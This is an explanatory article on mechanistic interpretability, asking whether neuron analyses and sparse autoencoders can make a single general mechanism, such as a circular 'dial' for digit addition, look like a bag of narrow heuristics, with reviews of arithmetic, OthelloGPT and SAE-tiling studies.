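# Can interpretability tools make one general algorithm look like many heuristics?

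## What is the difference between a general algorithm and a bag of heuristics?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers design the procedure that trains a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, but they do not write the steps it later uses to add two numbers or finish a sentence. Those steps end up in billions of numerical weights, and researchers try to recover the steps by measuring the network's internal activity and interfering with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

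A general algorithm is one mechanism that computes the answer in the same way for every input in a task's range, as column addition does for whole numbers. A heuristic is a narrow rule that responds to one pattern of inputs and promotes the outputs that fit it, such as favouring even answers when both numbers are even. A bag of heuristics is many such rules whose separate contributions add up to the answer, with no procedure that unites them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reported that four language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. But many interpretability tools cut a network into small parts, most of them idle on any given input, and this might make a single mechanism look like many narrow rules.

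### A table and a dial

There are at least two ways to find the last digit of the sum of two digits. One is to store 100 separate answers in a table, one for each possible pair. Another is to use a dial with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9 and spaced 36 degrees apart. The pointer starts at 0, turns by the first digit, then by the second, and stops at the answer. For 6 and 9, it moves fifteen places, passing 0 once, and stops at 5. Such a dial fits easily into a network because two numbers, the cosine and sine of an angle, are enough to fix a position on a circle.

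The table and the dial give identical outputs on all 100 possible inputs, so we can't tell which one a machine contains by looking only at its outputs.

The table is the extreme case, with rules so narrow that each covers a single input. Nikankin and colleagues would call it memorisation. A bag of heuristics has broader rules that overlap. Four rules could handle parity (for example, an even digit followed by an odd one promotes the odd answers), and 25 more could handle remainders after division by 5, each promoting two answers. For 6 and 9, the parity rule promotes 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the remainder rule promotes 0 and 5, so only 5 is promoted by both. These 29 rules also get all 100 sums right. One could fairly argue that rules which fit together this well are themselves an algorithm, since the line between a bag and an algorithm blurs once the rules leave no gaps and always combine in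 the same way.

The machines behave differently when someone changes their internals. Deleting one entry from the table makes one sum go wrong. Deleting the rule for an even digit followed by an odd one leaves 25 sums tied between two answers. Stopping the dial from making its second turn gives wrong answers for the 90 sums whose second digit is not 0. Differences like these are why mechanistic interpretability looks at internals. In the neuroscientist David Marr's terms, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies to the field, it works at the algorithmic level, because it studies how a system computes something and not only what it computes.

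Looking inside a network does not always show which algorithm it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search every place where a candidate algorithm might be implemented. They tried two incompatible algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, even when they altered internal states and checked whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Nobody can run such a search on a large model, so it is hard to know how bad the problem is there.

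In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, that resemble table entries. These parts respond when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and they promote answers ending in 5. The behaviour of such a part on that one pair of digits is consistent with either a stored fact or a slice of something like a dial.

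### Why the difference matters

If 6 and 9 never came up together in training, the table has no entry for that pair, but the dial still stops at 5. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as resting on the hypothesis that networks generalise through shared computation. If that is right, someone who has found the shared computation can predict how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried, without checking each one as they would have to with a table.

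The same question arises for reasoning and planning, where the answer matters more than it does for arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt ending in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have stored the link from Dallas to Austin directly. They found signs of both at once. When they replaced the model's internal activity for Texas with its activity for California, it answered "Sacramento". The step from state to capital looks like part of a reusable mechanism, since it also worked for a different state, but we can't tell from a handful of prompts how widely the model reuses it.

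If a model uses one mechanism for all its planning, people can monitor its plans by watching that mechanism. They can't do this if the model instead has thousands of shallow rules, each for looking ahead in one kind of text. Its good behavior in tested situations is then also weaker evidence of how it will behave in untested ones.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or other characters, and scores every token that might come next. It turns each incoming token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design, the transformer, in terms of its residual stream. At each token's position, the stream is a running total of the original vector and everything the layers so far have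 added to it. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so later layers can use what earlier ones produced.

Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. In the prompt "6 + 9 =", attention has to bring both digits to the equals sign before anything there can combine them. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position. Each of their neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. Elhage and colleagues point out that this crowds the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by 100 to one.

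Early work studied neurons one at a time, but a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). Newer tools try to extract these features, which are usually directions in the network's activations that are active on few inputs. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features in nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another a little, but this does little harm as long as few of them are active at once.

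### The tools

Sharkey and colleagues describe interpretability work as reverse engineering, in which researchers cut the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test it. Both later steps depend on the first, which is called decomposition.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) decomposes the activations at one place in a network. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to reconstruct those activations from a few active features at a time, drawn from a set much larger than the number of dimensions. Researchers then work out what each feature represents, mostly by looking at the texts on which it is active. The reconstruction is imperfect, and one remedy is to use a larger set of sparser features. Sharkey and colleagues note that, in the limit, this produces one feature for every data point. On the digit task, those features would match the table of 100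 facts, even if the network contains a dial.

A transcoder is a sparse substitute for an MLP layer that predicts the layer's output from its input. Its features therefore represent steps in a computation, whereas an SAE's features only describe a state. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) showed that researchers can use transcoders to trace how one feature contributes to another across layers, and to separate the input-dependent part of that contribution from the part that is the same for all inputs. The features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to the outputs of all later layers as well as their own.

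An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs by replacing a model's MLP layers with a CLT. Their largest CLT for a small 18-layer research model reproduced that model's next token on only about half of a varied set of prompts, so for each graph they add prompt-specific correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. They state that this match does not guarantee that the substitute and the model use the same mechanisms.

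Researchers mostly test a hypothesis about a model by intervening on the model itself. Ablation removes or neutralises a part, for instance by setting its activity to zero or to its average, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces part of the network's activity on one input with its activity on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". A researcher copies in activity from "The Louvre is in", one layer at a time. The layers that shift the answer towards "Paris" are the ones that deal with the landmark. Copying parts that handle only the grammar makes no difference, because the grammar is the same in both prompts.

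Patching activations from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer. Patching in the opposite direction shows which are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other, and that both hold only for the kinds of prompt tested. This limits what patching can show about whether a mechanism is general.

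### Three claims that sound alike

Saying that a model "uses a bag of heuristics" can conflate three claims: that the model contains heuristics, that an interpretability tool describes it as heuristics, and that this description is accurate but not the simplest one.

If a model contains heuristics, knocking out the rule for one pattern of inputs should mostly spare the others. But a tool can describe a model as a set of heuristics even when the network contains none, as an SAE with one feature per data point would. When the fragments come from how someone cut up the network, and not from the network itself, they are a decomposition artifact. Ameisen and colleagues qualify their result on addition, writing that "as viewed by CLTs", the models rely on several intermediate heuristics, with no single coherent program.

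A description can also be accurate but longer than necessary. A hundred statements such as "given 6 and 9, the dial stops at 5" can all be true, but one sentence explaining how the dial turns covers them all. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes that a good decomposition should be faithful, minimal and simple, and appeals to the principle of minimum description length, by which the shortest description of some data is the best one. The hundred statements fail that standard because the one sentence is shorter. Ameisen and colleagues likewise see no guarantee that CLT features are "the most parsimonious way to split up the computation".

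*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) draws the distinction that best organises these cases, dividing worries about SAEs and transcoders into failures of faithfulness and failures of simplicity. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote it as an informal note in August 2025 and asked readers to give it no more weight than remarks at a lab meeting. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation uses the same steps as the network, beyond giving the same outputs. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which put a list in the same order by different steps.

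Suppose a transcoder trained on the dial network contains a stored entry that responds to 6 and 9 by producing 5 directly. The network has no such entry, so the explanation is unfaithful and will mislead anyone who uses it to predict how the network behaves when part of it breaks or it receives an unusual input. Olah constructed a small example in which a transcoder memorises an input that the original layer treats like any other. The risk is reduced somewhat because a transcoder has to match the network's state after every layer, which leaves less room to compute the answer differently than if it only had to match the final answer.

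Now suppose instead that the tool yields ten features, one for each position where the pointer can stop. These features track the dial correctly, but they don't show that the ten positions lie on one circle or that one operation moves the pointer between them. This is a failure of simplicity. Olah's example is of the same type. It involves a feature manifold, which is a curve or surface in activation space along which a model represents a continuous quantity. Many discrete features can approximate the manifold accurately.

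Olah considers unfaithfulness a worse fault than a lack of simplicity, which he calls "more of a tax" on understanding, though he grants that many complaints involve both and that faithfulness is probably a matter of degree. That ranking makes sense for someone who wants explanations to be true, but a lack of simplicity is enough to mislead someone who wants to know whether a model has a general algorithm. A researcher who finds ten accurate features and concludes that the network follows ten separate rules is wrong about the network, even though all ten features are real.

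## What did the studies that found heuristics measure?

The best-known reports of heuristics in transformers examined individual neurons rather than SAE or transcoder features. They are a study of arithmetic by Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) and a 2024 study of a network that plays the board game Othello. Neurons are part of the original network, so these results can't come from a substitute that learned to do the computation differently. But a neuron may be the wrong unit to study. In a population code, many neurons jointly represent one quantity, and each responds most strongly to a different value of it. Someone who studied ten such neurons one at a time would find ten narrow detectors and might miss the quantity they represent together.

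### Locating the arithmetic circuit

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models: Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt had four tokens, as in "226-68=". These models treat whole numbers up to a limit (1,000 for the Llama models) as single tokens, so they have to produce the answer, 158, in one step rather than digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which split numbers into digits might work differently.

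The researchers first looked for the circuit, the smallest set of model parts that computes the answer. Using activation patching, they copied activity from an unrelated prompt such as "21+17=" into a run on "226-68=", one attention head or MLP layer at a time, and measured how the probabilities of 158 (the original answer) and 38 (the unrelated prompt's answer) changed. Each part's score is the average of two ratios, the rise in the probability of 38 divided by its old value and the fall in the probability of 158 divided by its new value. If replacing a part's activity doubles the probability of 38 and halves the probability of 158, that part scores 1.

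Few attention heads mattered, and in Llama3-8B the same three served all four arithmetic operators. One copied the first number to the position of the equals sign, another copied the operator, and the third copied the second number. MLP layers in the second half of the model then did most of the computation at that position. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, confirmed this. They could recover the answer reliably only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

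To check that the circuit was enough, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with its average over all arithmetic prompts. Let *s* be the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. Then

faithfulness = (*s* with only the circuit − *s* with nothing) / (*s* with the whole model − *s* with nothing),

where "nothing" means that every part has its average activity. The circuit reached 0.96 on average across the four operators. Despite its name, this quantity is not mechanistic faithfulness, because it compares only outputs. It also compares scores and not right answers, so a circuit that always ranked the correct answer a close second could do well on it and get every sum wrong.

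The study used only prompts that the model answered correctly, to reduce noise. For Llama3-8B, this removes about one prompt in twenty. But Pythia gets only 4% of its subtractions right, so its subtraction circuit is based on a small and perhaps unusual minority of cases. The filter also makes a rule that works on only some inputs look as reliable as one that works on all of them.

Patching one neuron at a time then showed that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Across 16 layers of Llama3-8B, that is about 3,200 neurons for each operator. The small number isn't evidence for heuristics over a general algorithm, which would not need every neuron either.

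Nikankin and colleagues analysed each operator separately because the lists of important neurons differed. On average, 54% of the neurons that appeared on at least one of two operators' lists appeared on both. Because the lists are equally long, roughly 70% of the neurons on one list are also on the other. A neuron on both can receive one label for addition and another for subtraction, but these labels do not show what it does in common for both. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) later examined another kind of shared function and found a core of the same neurons at work whether a problem appears in symbols, Python code or words.

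### Matching neurons to rules

The study plotted each important neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt and identified which number tokens the neuron's output promotes. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Another, in layer 31, responds to sums around 250 and most strongly promotes the tokens 254, 255 and 253. The study calls these direct heuristics, because the neuron itself promotes plausible answers. Indirect heuristics respond to one of the two numbers and pass information on to later layers.

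After studying such plots, they defined five kinds of rule. Under the first four, a neuron might respond to a range of values, to a remainder (such as numbers that leave 2 after division by 5), to a pattern of digits, or to two equal numbers. The fifth kind, used only for division, promotes a small set of unrelated results.

A program then checked which rules each neuron matched. If an indirect rule covers 1,000 prompts, the program takes the 1,000 prompts on which the neuron is most active. For a direct rule of the same size, it takes the 1,000 prompts on which the neuron most promotes the correct answer. The neuron matches the rule if the rule covers at least 60% of these prompts. A neuron could match several rules, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator matched at least one.

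A match is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. "The first number is even" covers half of all prompts, so a neuron unrelated to parity would overlap with it by about 50%, not far below the threshold. For a particular remainder after division by 13, the overlap by chance is about 8%, so 60% is strong evidence. The program also had many rules to try, including 83 remainder rules for each of the two numbers and 83 for the result.

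Nobody knows the true labels, so the authors chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand. They acknowledge that their categories are human abstractions imposed on the model, and suggest that a method without this bias would be better. They could identify no pattern in the neurons that matched none of the categories, but they allow that these too might be heuristics, of a kind that people don't recognise. If so, hardly any neuron could count as evidence against a bag of heuristics.

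### Removing the rules

Two ablation experiments tested whether the matched neurons do what their labels suggest. In the first, the authors set all the neurons for one type of heuristic at a time to zero, then measured accuracy on 100 prompts that the heuristic covers and 100 that it doesn't, all of which the model had answered correctly. For most heuristics, accuracy fell further on the covered prompts, where it dropped by an average of 29 points from a starting level of 95%.

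So the model still got about two thirds of these prompts right. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons don't respond to every prompt their rule covers, and the model uses several unrelated heuristics for each prompt, so the others still support the answer when one is removed.

The second experiment tested each prompt separately. The two numbers in the prompt and the correct answer determined which heuristics should apply, and the experiment removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. For comparison, it instead removed the same number of neurons belonging to heuristics that should not apply. Removing the neurons for heuristics that should apply did far more damage in all four models.

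This comparison is a weaker test than it seems. Because of how the program selected neurons, one that matches an inapplicable rule is usually most active on other prompts, so setting it to zero changes little. A neuron that matches an applicable direct rule raises the correct answer's score, so removing it must lower that score. Both would also be true of neurons in a population code.

### Failed prompts and earlier checkpoints

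If a model answers by adding up heuristics, it might fail when too few of them apply. To test this, the authors compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed prompts had *more* associated heuristic neurons on average, but the total contribution of all the heuristic neurons to the correct answer's score was slightly lower.

This counts against the idea that every applicable rule contributes equally to the answer. It is compatible with rules that have different weights, which is how the authors interpret it. But it would fit equally well with a population code, where the answer depends on the balance of activity across many neurons and not on how many are active.

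The study also tested whether heuristics had displaced some earlier mechanism during training. It examined copies of Pythia that the model's developers had published from many stages of training, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the last at step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would still be heuristics at the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen separately for each prompt as before, brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

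There was no sign of an earlier algorithm that later faded. However, even the fully trained Pythia gets only 30% of additions right, compared with 97% for Llama3-8B, and a model that becomes good at arithmetic may develop differently.

### A network that plays Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change sides. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on sequences of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Its top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 predictions. Researchers had already used linear probes to show that its activations encode who holds each square. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) investigated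 how the model computes the state of the board and uses it to predict legal moves.

To answer the first question, they traced what one neuron in an early layer does. If the latest move was on A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It also responds when B4 or C4 belongs to the player, and later layers have to correct this error. The rule does not apply to equivalent squares elsewhere on the board. One would not expect either the error or this limitation from a procedure that treats all squares alike.

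On the second question, they treated neurons as yes-or-no detectors of the patterns that make a move legal. The board has 1,036 such patterns, 15 to 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons that detected a group of patterns for one move with an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 positions. (F1 combines how often a detector is right when it is active with what share of the relevant cases it catches, and a perfect detector scores 1.) Neurons in three of the later layers covered 75.2% of the patterns at this standard and 90.6% at a looser one.

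The ablations had smaller effects than these scores might suggest. Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average, while the probabilities of other moves changed by only 0.03%. In the final layer, removing one raised the probability of its move by 15%, so the neurons there suppress their moves.

These neurons fit their labels far more closely than a 60% overlap requires, but it's less clear that they make up a bag of heuristics. Writing out the game's single rule for every square, direction and length of line produces exactly the 1,036 patterns. In a comment on the Othello study, one reader pointed out that a program that checks many squares in parallel can look like a mass of unrelated local computations. The reader also suggested that a list of checks is an algorithm if a short description generates the whole list. The legal-move neurons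 might meet that standard, but the neuron for A4 apparently does not.

Another reader noted that a transformer with eight layers has too few to replay a game move by move, so a set of partial rules may be close to the best it can do. Lin and colleagues called the bag of heuristics their "best guess", but could not rule out that the network also learns one succinct algorithm.

In a follow-up with a better control, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. For each square, the team picked two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They removed the neurons that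 the trees linked to one of the patterns, then tested the same move in positions where only that pattern was present and in positions where only the other was.

The same move is therefore legal in both conditions, but for different reasons. Nikankin and colleagues' covered and uncovered prompts are not matched in this way. The probability of the move fell by 5.7 percentage points when the targeted pattern was present and by 3.1 points when the other pattern was present. The effect was selective, but the drop for the other pattern, which the removed neurons should not have affected, was more than half as large.

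Singh and colleagues list their focus on single neurons as a limitation, since a tree for each neuron can miss computations spread across a group. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) tested a specific theory of how MLP layers compute which discs flip and found it false. He took this as "mild evidence" against the idea that individual neurons perform interpretable rules.

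### Does selective damage show that the rules are separate?

All these ablations rely on the inference that if removing certain neurons harms performance more on the inputs a rule covers than on other inputs, those neurons implement the rule separately from the rest. Neuropsychologists long reasoned about brain injuries in the same way. If one patient had more trouble with abstract words and another with concrete words, they might infer that the brain handles the two kinds of words with separate systems.

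McClelland and Lupyan, in *Commentary on Thomas*, describe how a single integrated system can instead produce both deficits if one kind of item depends more on one part of the system and the other kind depends more on another part. One of their examples is David Plaut's 1995 network, built on the idea that abstract and concrete words differ in how many features of meaning they have. Damaging different connections in that network could make either kind of word harder to read than the other.

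In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip from an early games console, whose workings are undisputed. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would still start. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 each stopped just one game, according to Communications of the ACM. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, and Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from the damage that some are specific to Donkey Kong.

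The ten-position dial illustrates how the same thing might happen in arithmetic. Suppose earlier layers have already turned the pointer, and ten neurons, one for each digit, pass on its position. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the pointer and the neuron's position, or zero if the cosine is negative. Each neuron pushes the output towards its own position in proportion to its activation. With all ten in place, the sideways pushes cancel out, and the output points to the correct digit.

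These neurons would pass the matching test perfectly. Of the 100 sums of two digits, the ten that most activate the neuron for 5 are the ten that end in 5, and 5 is the answer the neuron promotes most, so it would be classified as a direct heuristic for results ending in 5.

Removing this neuron alone causes no errors, because the output never shifts by as much as 18 degrees, half the distance between positions. If the neuron for 6 is also removed, all sums ending in 4, 5, 6 or 7 are wrong and the other 60 are still right. Accuracy then falls by 100 points on the 20 sums that the two supposed rules cover, and by 25 points on the other 80. Nikankin and colleagues found this kind of difference, but here it comes from ten neurons that share one quantity. The errors among the 80 uncovered sums are all on those ending in 4 and 7, next to the removed positions, but an average over all 80 would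 hide this pattern.

Real models could have several such structures at once. In Fourier accounts of addition, a model places numbers on several circles. If these accounts are right, neurons for parity and other remainders are slices of those circles. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that some heuristic neurons are parts of larger circuits that each handle one digit position.

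### The best reply from the arithmetic data

Nikankin and colleagues' best evidence against a general algorithm elsewhere in the model comes from removing heuristic neurons prompt by prompt. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy almost to zero, whereas a separate algorithm should have kept producing correct answers. On their project page, they conclude that another, algorithm-based mechanism is unlikely. The result is good support for that conclusion, at least in a model as weak at arithmetic as Pythia, but it doesn't show whether the heuristic neurons together carry out an algorithm.

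The variety of neurons gives some support to the paper's view that the model uses heuristics. For the prompt "226-68=", the model uses some neurons that respond to the range of the result and others that respond to properties of a single number. One dial would produce neurons that differ only in their preferred position, so a general algorithm would need several dials, and something that tracks approximate size, to produce this variety. Neurons that respond when the two numbers are equal seem even harder to explain with dials, because a dial treats 7 + 7 no differently from 7 + 8. But the paper's example of such a neuron comes from subtraction, where two equal numbers always give 0, so a neuron that responded to results of 0 would behave the same way.

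Llama3-8B gets about 3% of additions wrong even when both numbers are no greater than 300, and many heuristic neurons don't activate on some of the prompts their rule covers. Exact column addition would show neither failure, so both are some evidence for heuristics. But a network may also carry out a single procedure imprecisely, and a neuron with the wrong label will seem to miss prompts when it actually responds to something else.

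## How can a sparse autoencoder split one variable into many features?

Unlike neurons, SAE features come from a second round of training with its own objective. Training on that objective can split one continuous quantity into many narrow features, even when the network processes the quantity as a single variable.

### The objective

An SAE takes in an activation vector *x* from one place in a network. Its encoder turns *x* into a list of feature activations *f*, none of them negative and most of them zero. Its decoder has one direction of length 1 for each feature. It multiplies each direction by that feature's activation and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *x̂*. Leaving aside some constant offsets, training minimises the average of

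loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ *S*(*f*).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. *S*(*f*) is either the number of active features (an L0 penalty) or the sum of their activations (an L1 penalty), and the researcher chooses the penalty's weight, λ. A common alternative, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations for each input.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the network's behaviour. The sparsity term is there because researchers prefer few features to be active at once. If the network represents a quantity using several directions at once, training the autoencoder may produce a sparser encoding than the network's own.

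### A circle cut into tiles

Suppose a network represents an angle as a point on a circle of radius 1, and all angles are equally common. Four features, one in each direction along the two axes, can reconstruct any point exactly. (Two wouldn't be enough, because activations can't be negative.) For example, a point at 30 degrees is 0.87 of one feature plus 0.5 of another. Two features are active at almost every angle, so the L0 penalty is 2λ.

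Now take *N* features, evenly spaced around the circle, and let only the nearest one be active. For a point at an angle δ from that feature's direction, the best activation is cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin² δ. Each feature covers the angles from −π/*N* to π/*N* on either side of its direction, and averaging over that range gives

mean squared error = 1/2 − (*N*/4π) sin(2π/*N*).

| Features | Active at once | Mean squared error | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
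|---|---|---|---|
| 4, along the axes | 2 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.282 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.113 |

Sixteen features with one active at a time therefore give a lower loss than the exact solution once λ exceeds about 0.013. The error falls to roughly a quarter each time *N* doubles, so for any λ above zero, a large enough *N* gives a lower loss than the exact solution, provided the SAE has that many features to spare. Covering a feature manifold with many features that are each active on only a small stretch is called tiling.

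Tiling the ten-position dial loses no accuracy, because ten features, one pointing at each position, reconstruct every position exactly with a single active feature. With the axis features, eight of the ten positions need two active features, so the ten tiles have the lower loss at any positive λ.

An L1 penalty also favors splitting a variable into more features, because it penalizes the sum of the activations. A point halfway between two axes, at distance 1 from the origin, requires an activation of 0.71 on each axis feature, for a total of 1.41. With a feature that points at it, the same point requires an activation of only 1.

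### Do trained SAEs tile?

The calculation shows which solution has the lower loss, but training may not find it. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. They show solutions with 4, 8 and 24 features, which divide the circle into progressively shorter arcs. Each added feature reduced the loss only slightly, but the loss kept falling for dozens of features.

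All of those points were the same distance from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, on spheres of several dimensions, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension. On a plane, this solution has four features along the axes. They consider this case more realistic because features in real networks vary in strength, and they think it is probably the best argument against runaway tiling.

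The encoder may explain the difference. Both kinds of SAE in these experiments switch a feature on when its input passes a fixed threshold, so a feature that covers a narrow arc for weak activations covers a wide one for strong activations. A TopK encoder instead compares the features with one another, and doubling the length of the activation vector doesn't change their ranking, so a TopK SAE could still tile a circle of varying radius.

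Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out when an SAE has no choice. Splitting is unavoidable if the SAE may use fewer active features on a multidimensional feature than that feature has dimensions, and the reconstruction error has to be low. Let *d* be the number of dimensions, *k* the number of features that may be active at once, *t* the length of the activation vector, and ε the largest error allowed. For *k* < *d*, the SAE needs at least

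*C* (*t*/ε)^((*d* − *k*)/*k*)

features, where *C* doesn't depend on ε. For a circle with one active feature, the exponent is 1, so halving the allowed error doubles this minimum. With eight dimensions and two active features, the exponent is 3, and halving the error multiplies the minimum by eight. Once *k* reaches *d*, a fixed set of *d* directions is enough, and nothing forces a split.

The theorem assumes that the feature's possible values fill at least a patch of the sphere in their subspace. A circle does this in its plane, but the bound doesn't apply to a curve that winds through six dimensions, because the curve doesn't fill such a patch.

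Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that under an L1 penalty, adding a direction lowers the best achievable loss even if the SAE already has a full set of axes. They don't claim this for TopK, but they found heavy splitting in TopK SAEs trained on artificial data when too few features were active. With 64 SAE features active per input, about 32 accounted for most of the SAE's output on a 16-dimensional feature in the data. With 32 active, that number rose to 647. For 4-dimensional features, it stayed near 8 throughout. The counts of 32 and 8 are again two SAE features per dimension.

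A large SAE must also divide its features among everything the network represents. In the scaling model of Michaud and colleagues, the *i*-th most common feature in the data appears with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold tiled with *n* SAE features falls as *n*^−β. If β is smaller than α, tiling common manifolds more finely lowers the loss more than discovering rare features. In one simulation with a single manifold of this kind, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million of the features in the data.

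They leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. Heavy tiling should produce many features that point in nearly the same direction, and they found few of these in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2. They found more in SAEs for an image-recognition network, though these might be duplicates rather than tiling.

### Curves in a language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

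- In **capture**, a small fixed set of features spans the manifold's subspace, and the same features are active all along it. The four axis features on the circle come close to this, although only two of them are active at a time.
- In **shattering**, each feature is active on its own region and nearly silent elsewhere, like the sixteen tiles.
- In **dilution**, several features are active at every point, the active sets overlap heavily, and no small group accounts for the whole.

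To see when each occurs, they built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, with four present in each sample. They then trained TopK SAEs that allowed between 3 and 25 active features. The SAEs captured manifolds best at an intermediate setting. They split manifolds among features shared with other manifolds when too few features could be active, and spread each manifold over redundant features when too many could. So a researcher can't avoid fragmentation just by allowing more active features, and in a real network nobody knows the right number in advance.

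Next they looked for real manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model sentences that differed in one quantity, such as a temperature, an age, a year or a day of the week, and found that the activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation along the temperature curve smoothly and predictably changed the words the model chose to describe the weather, so the model uses the curve.

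None of the five SAE designs that Bhalla and colleagues tested captured these manifolds compactly. The share of variation explained kept growing well after the number of features matched the number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that became active every ten years, in response to the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Individually, these features look much like the remainder and range rules that Nikankin and colleagues assigned to neurons, but Bhalla and colleagues interpret them as pieces of one helix. Finding a helix doesn't prove that the model uses it as a single object in every task involving years, and their steering experiment tested only a few such tasks.

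Individual features matched poorly across SAEs, but the positions that the features jointly assigned to points on a manifold matched well. This is what we would expect if the manifold is present in the network and each SAE divides it into features in its own way.

### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE contains all the pieces of a manifold, it should be possible to find out which ones belong together. Grouping features that point in similar directions fails, because features that span a subspace may be at right angles to each other, and so may features that tile distant parts of a curve.

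Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, a tool from the physics of magnets, to analyse which features are active together. It gives each pair of features a coupling, which is positive if the two are active together more often than expected given the other features, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture should produce positive couplings within a group, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. Grouping features by the strength of their couplings, regardless of sign, recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. It also revealed a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement error in scientific writing.

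The authors still call the method unreliable, because a feature that responds to several things blurs the pattern. Their comparison of grouping methods on Llama also covered only three manifolds and three features from each.

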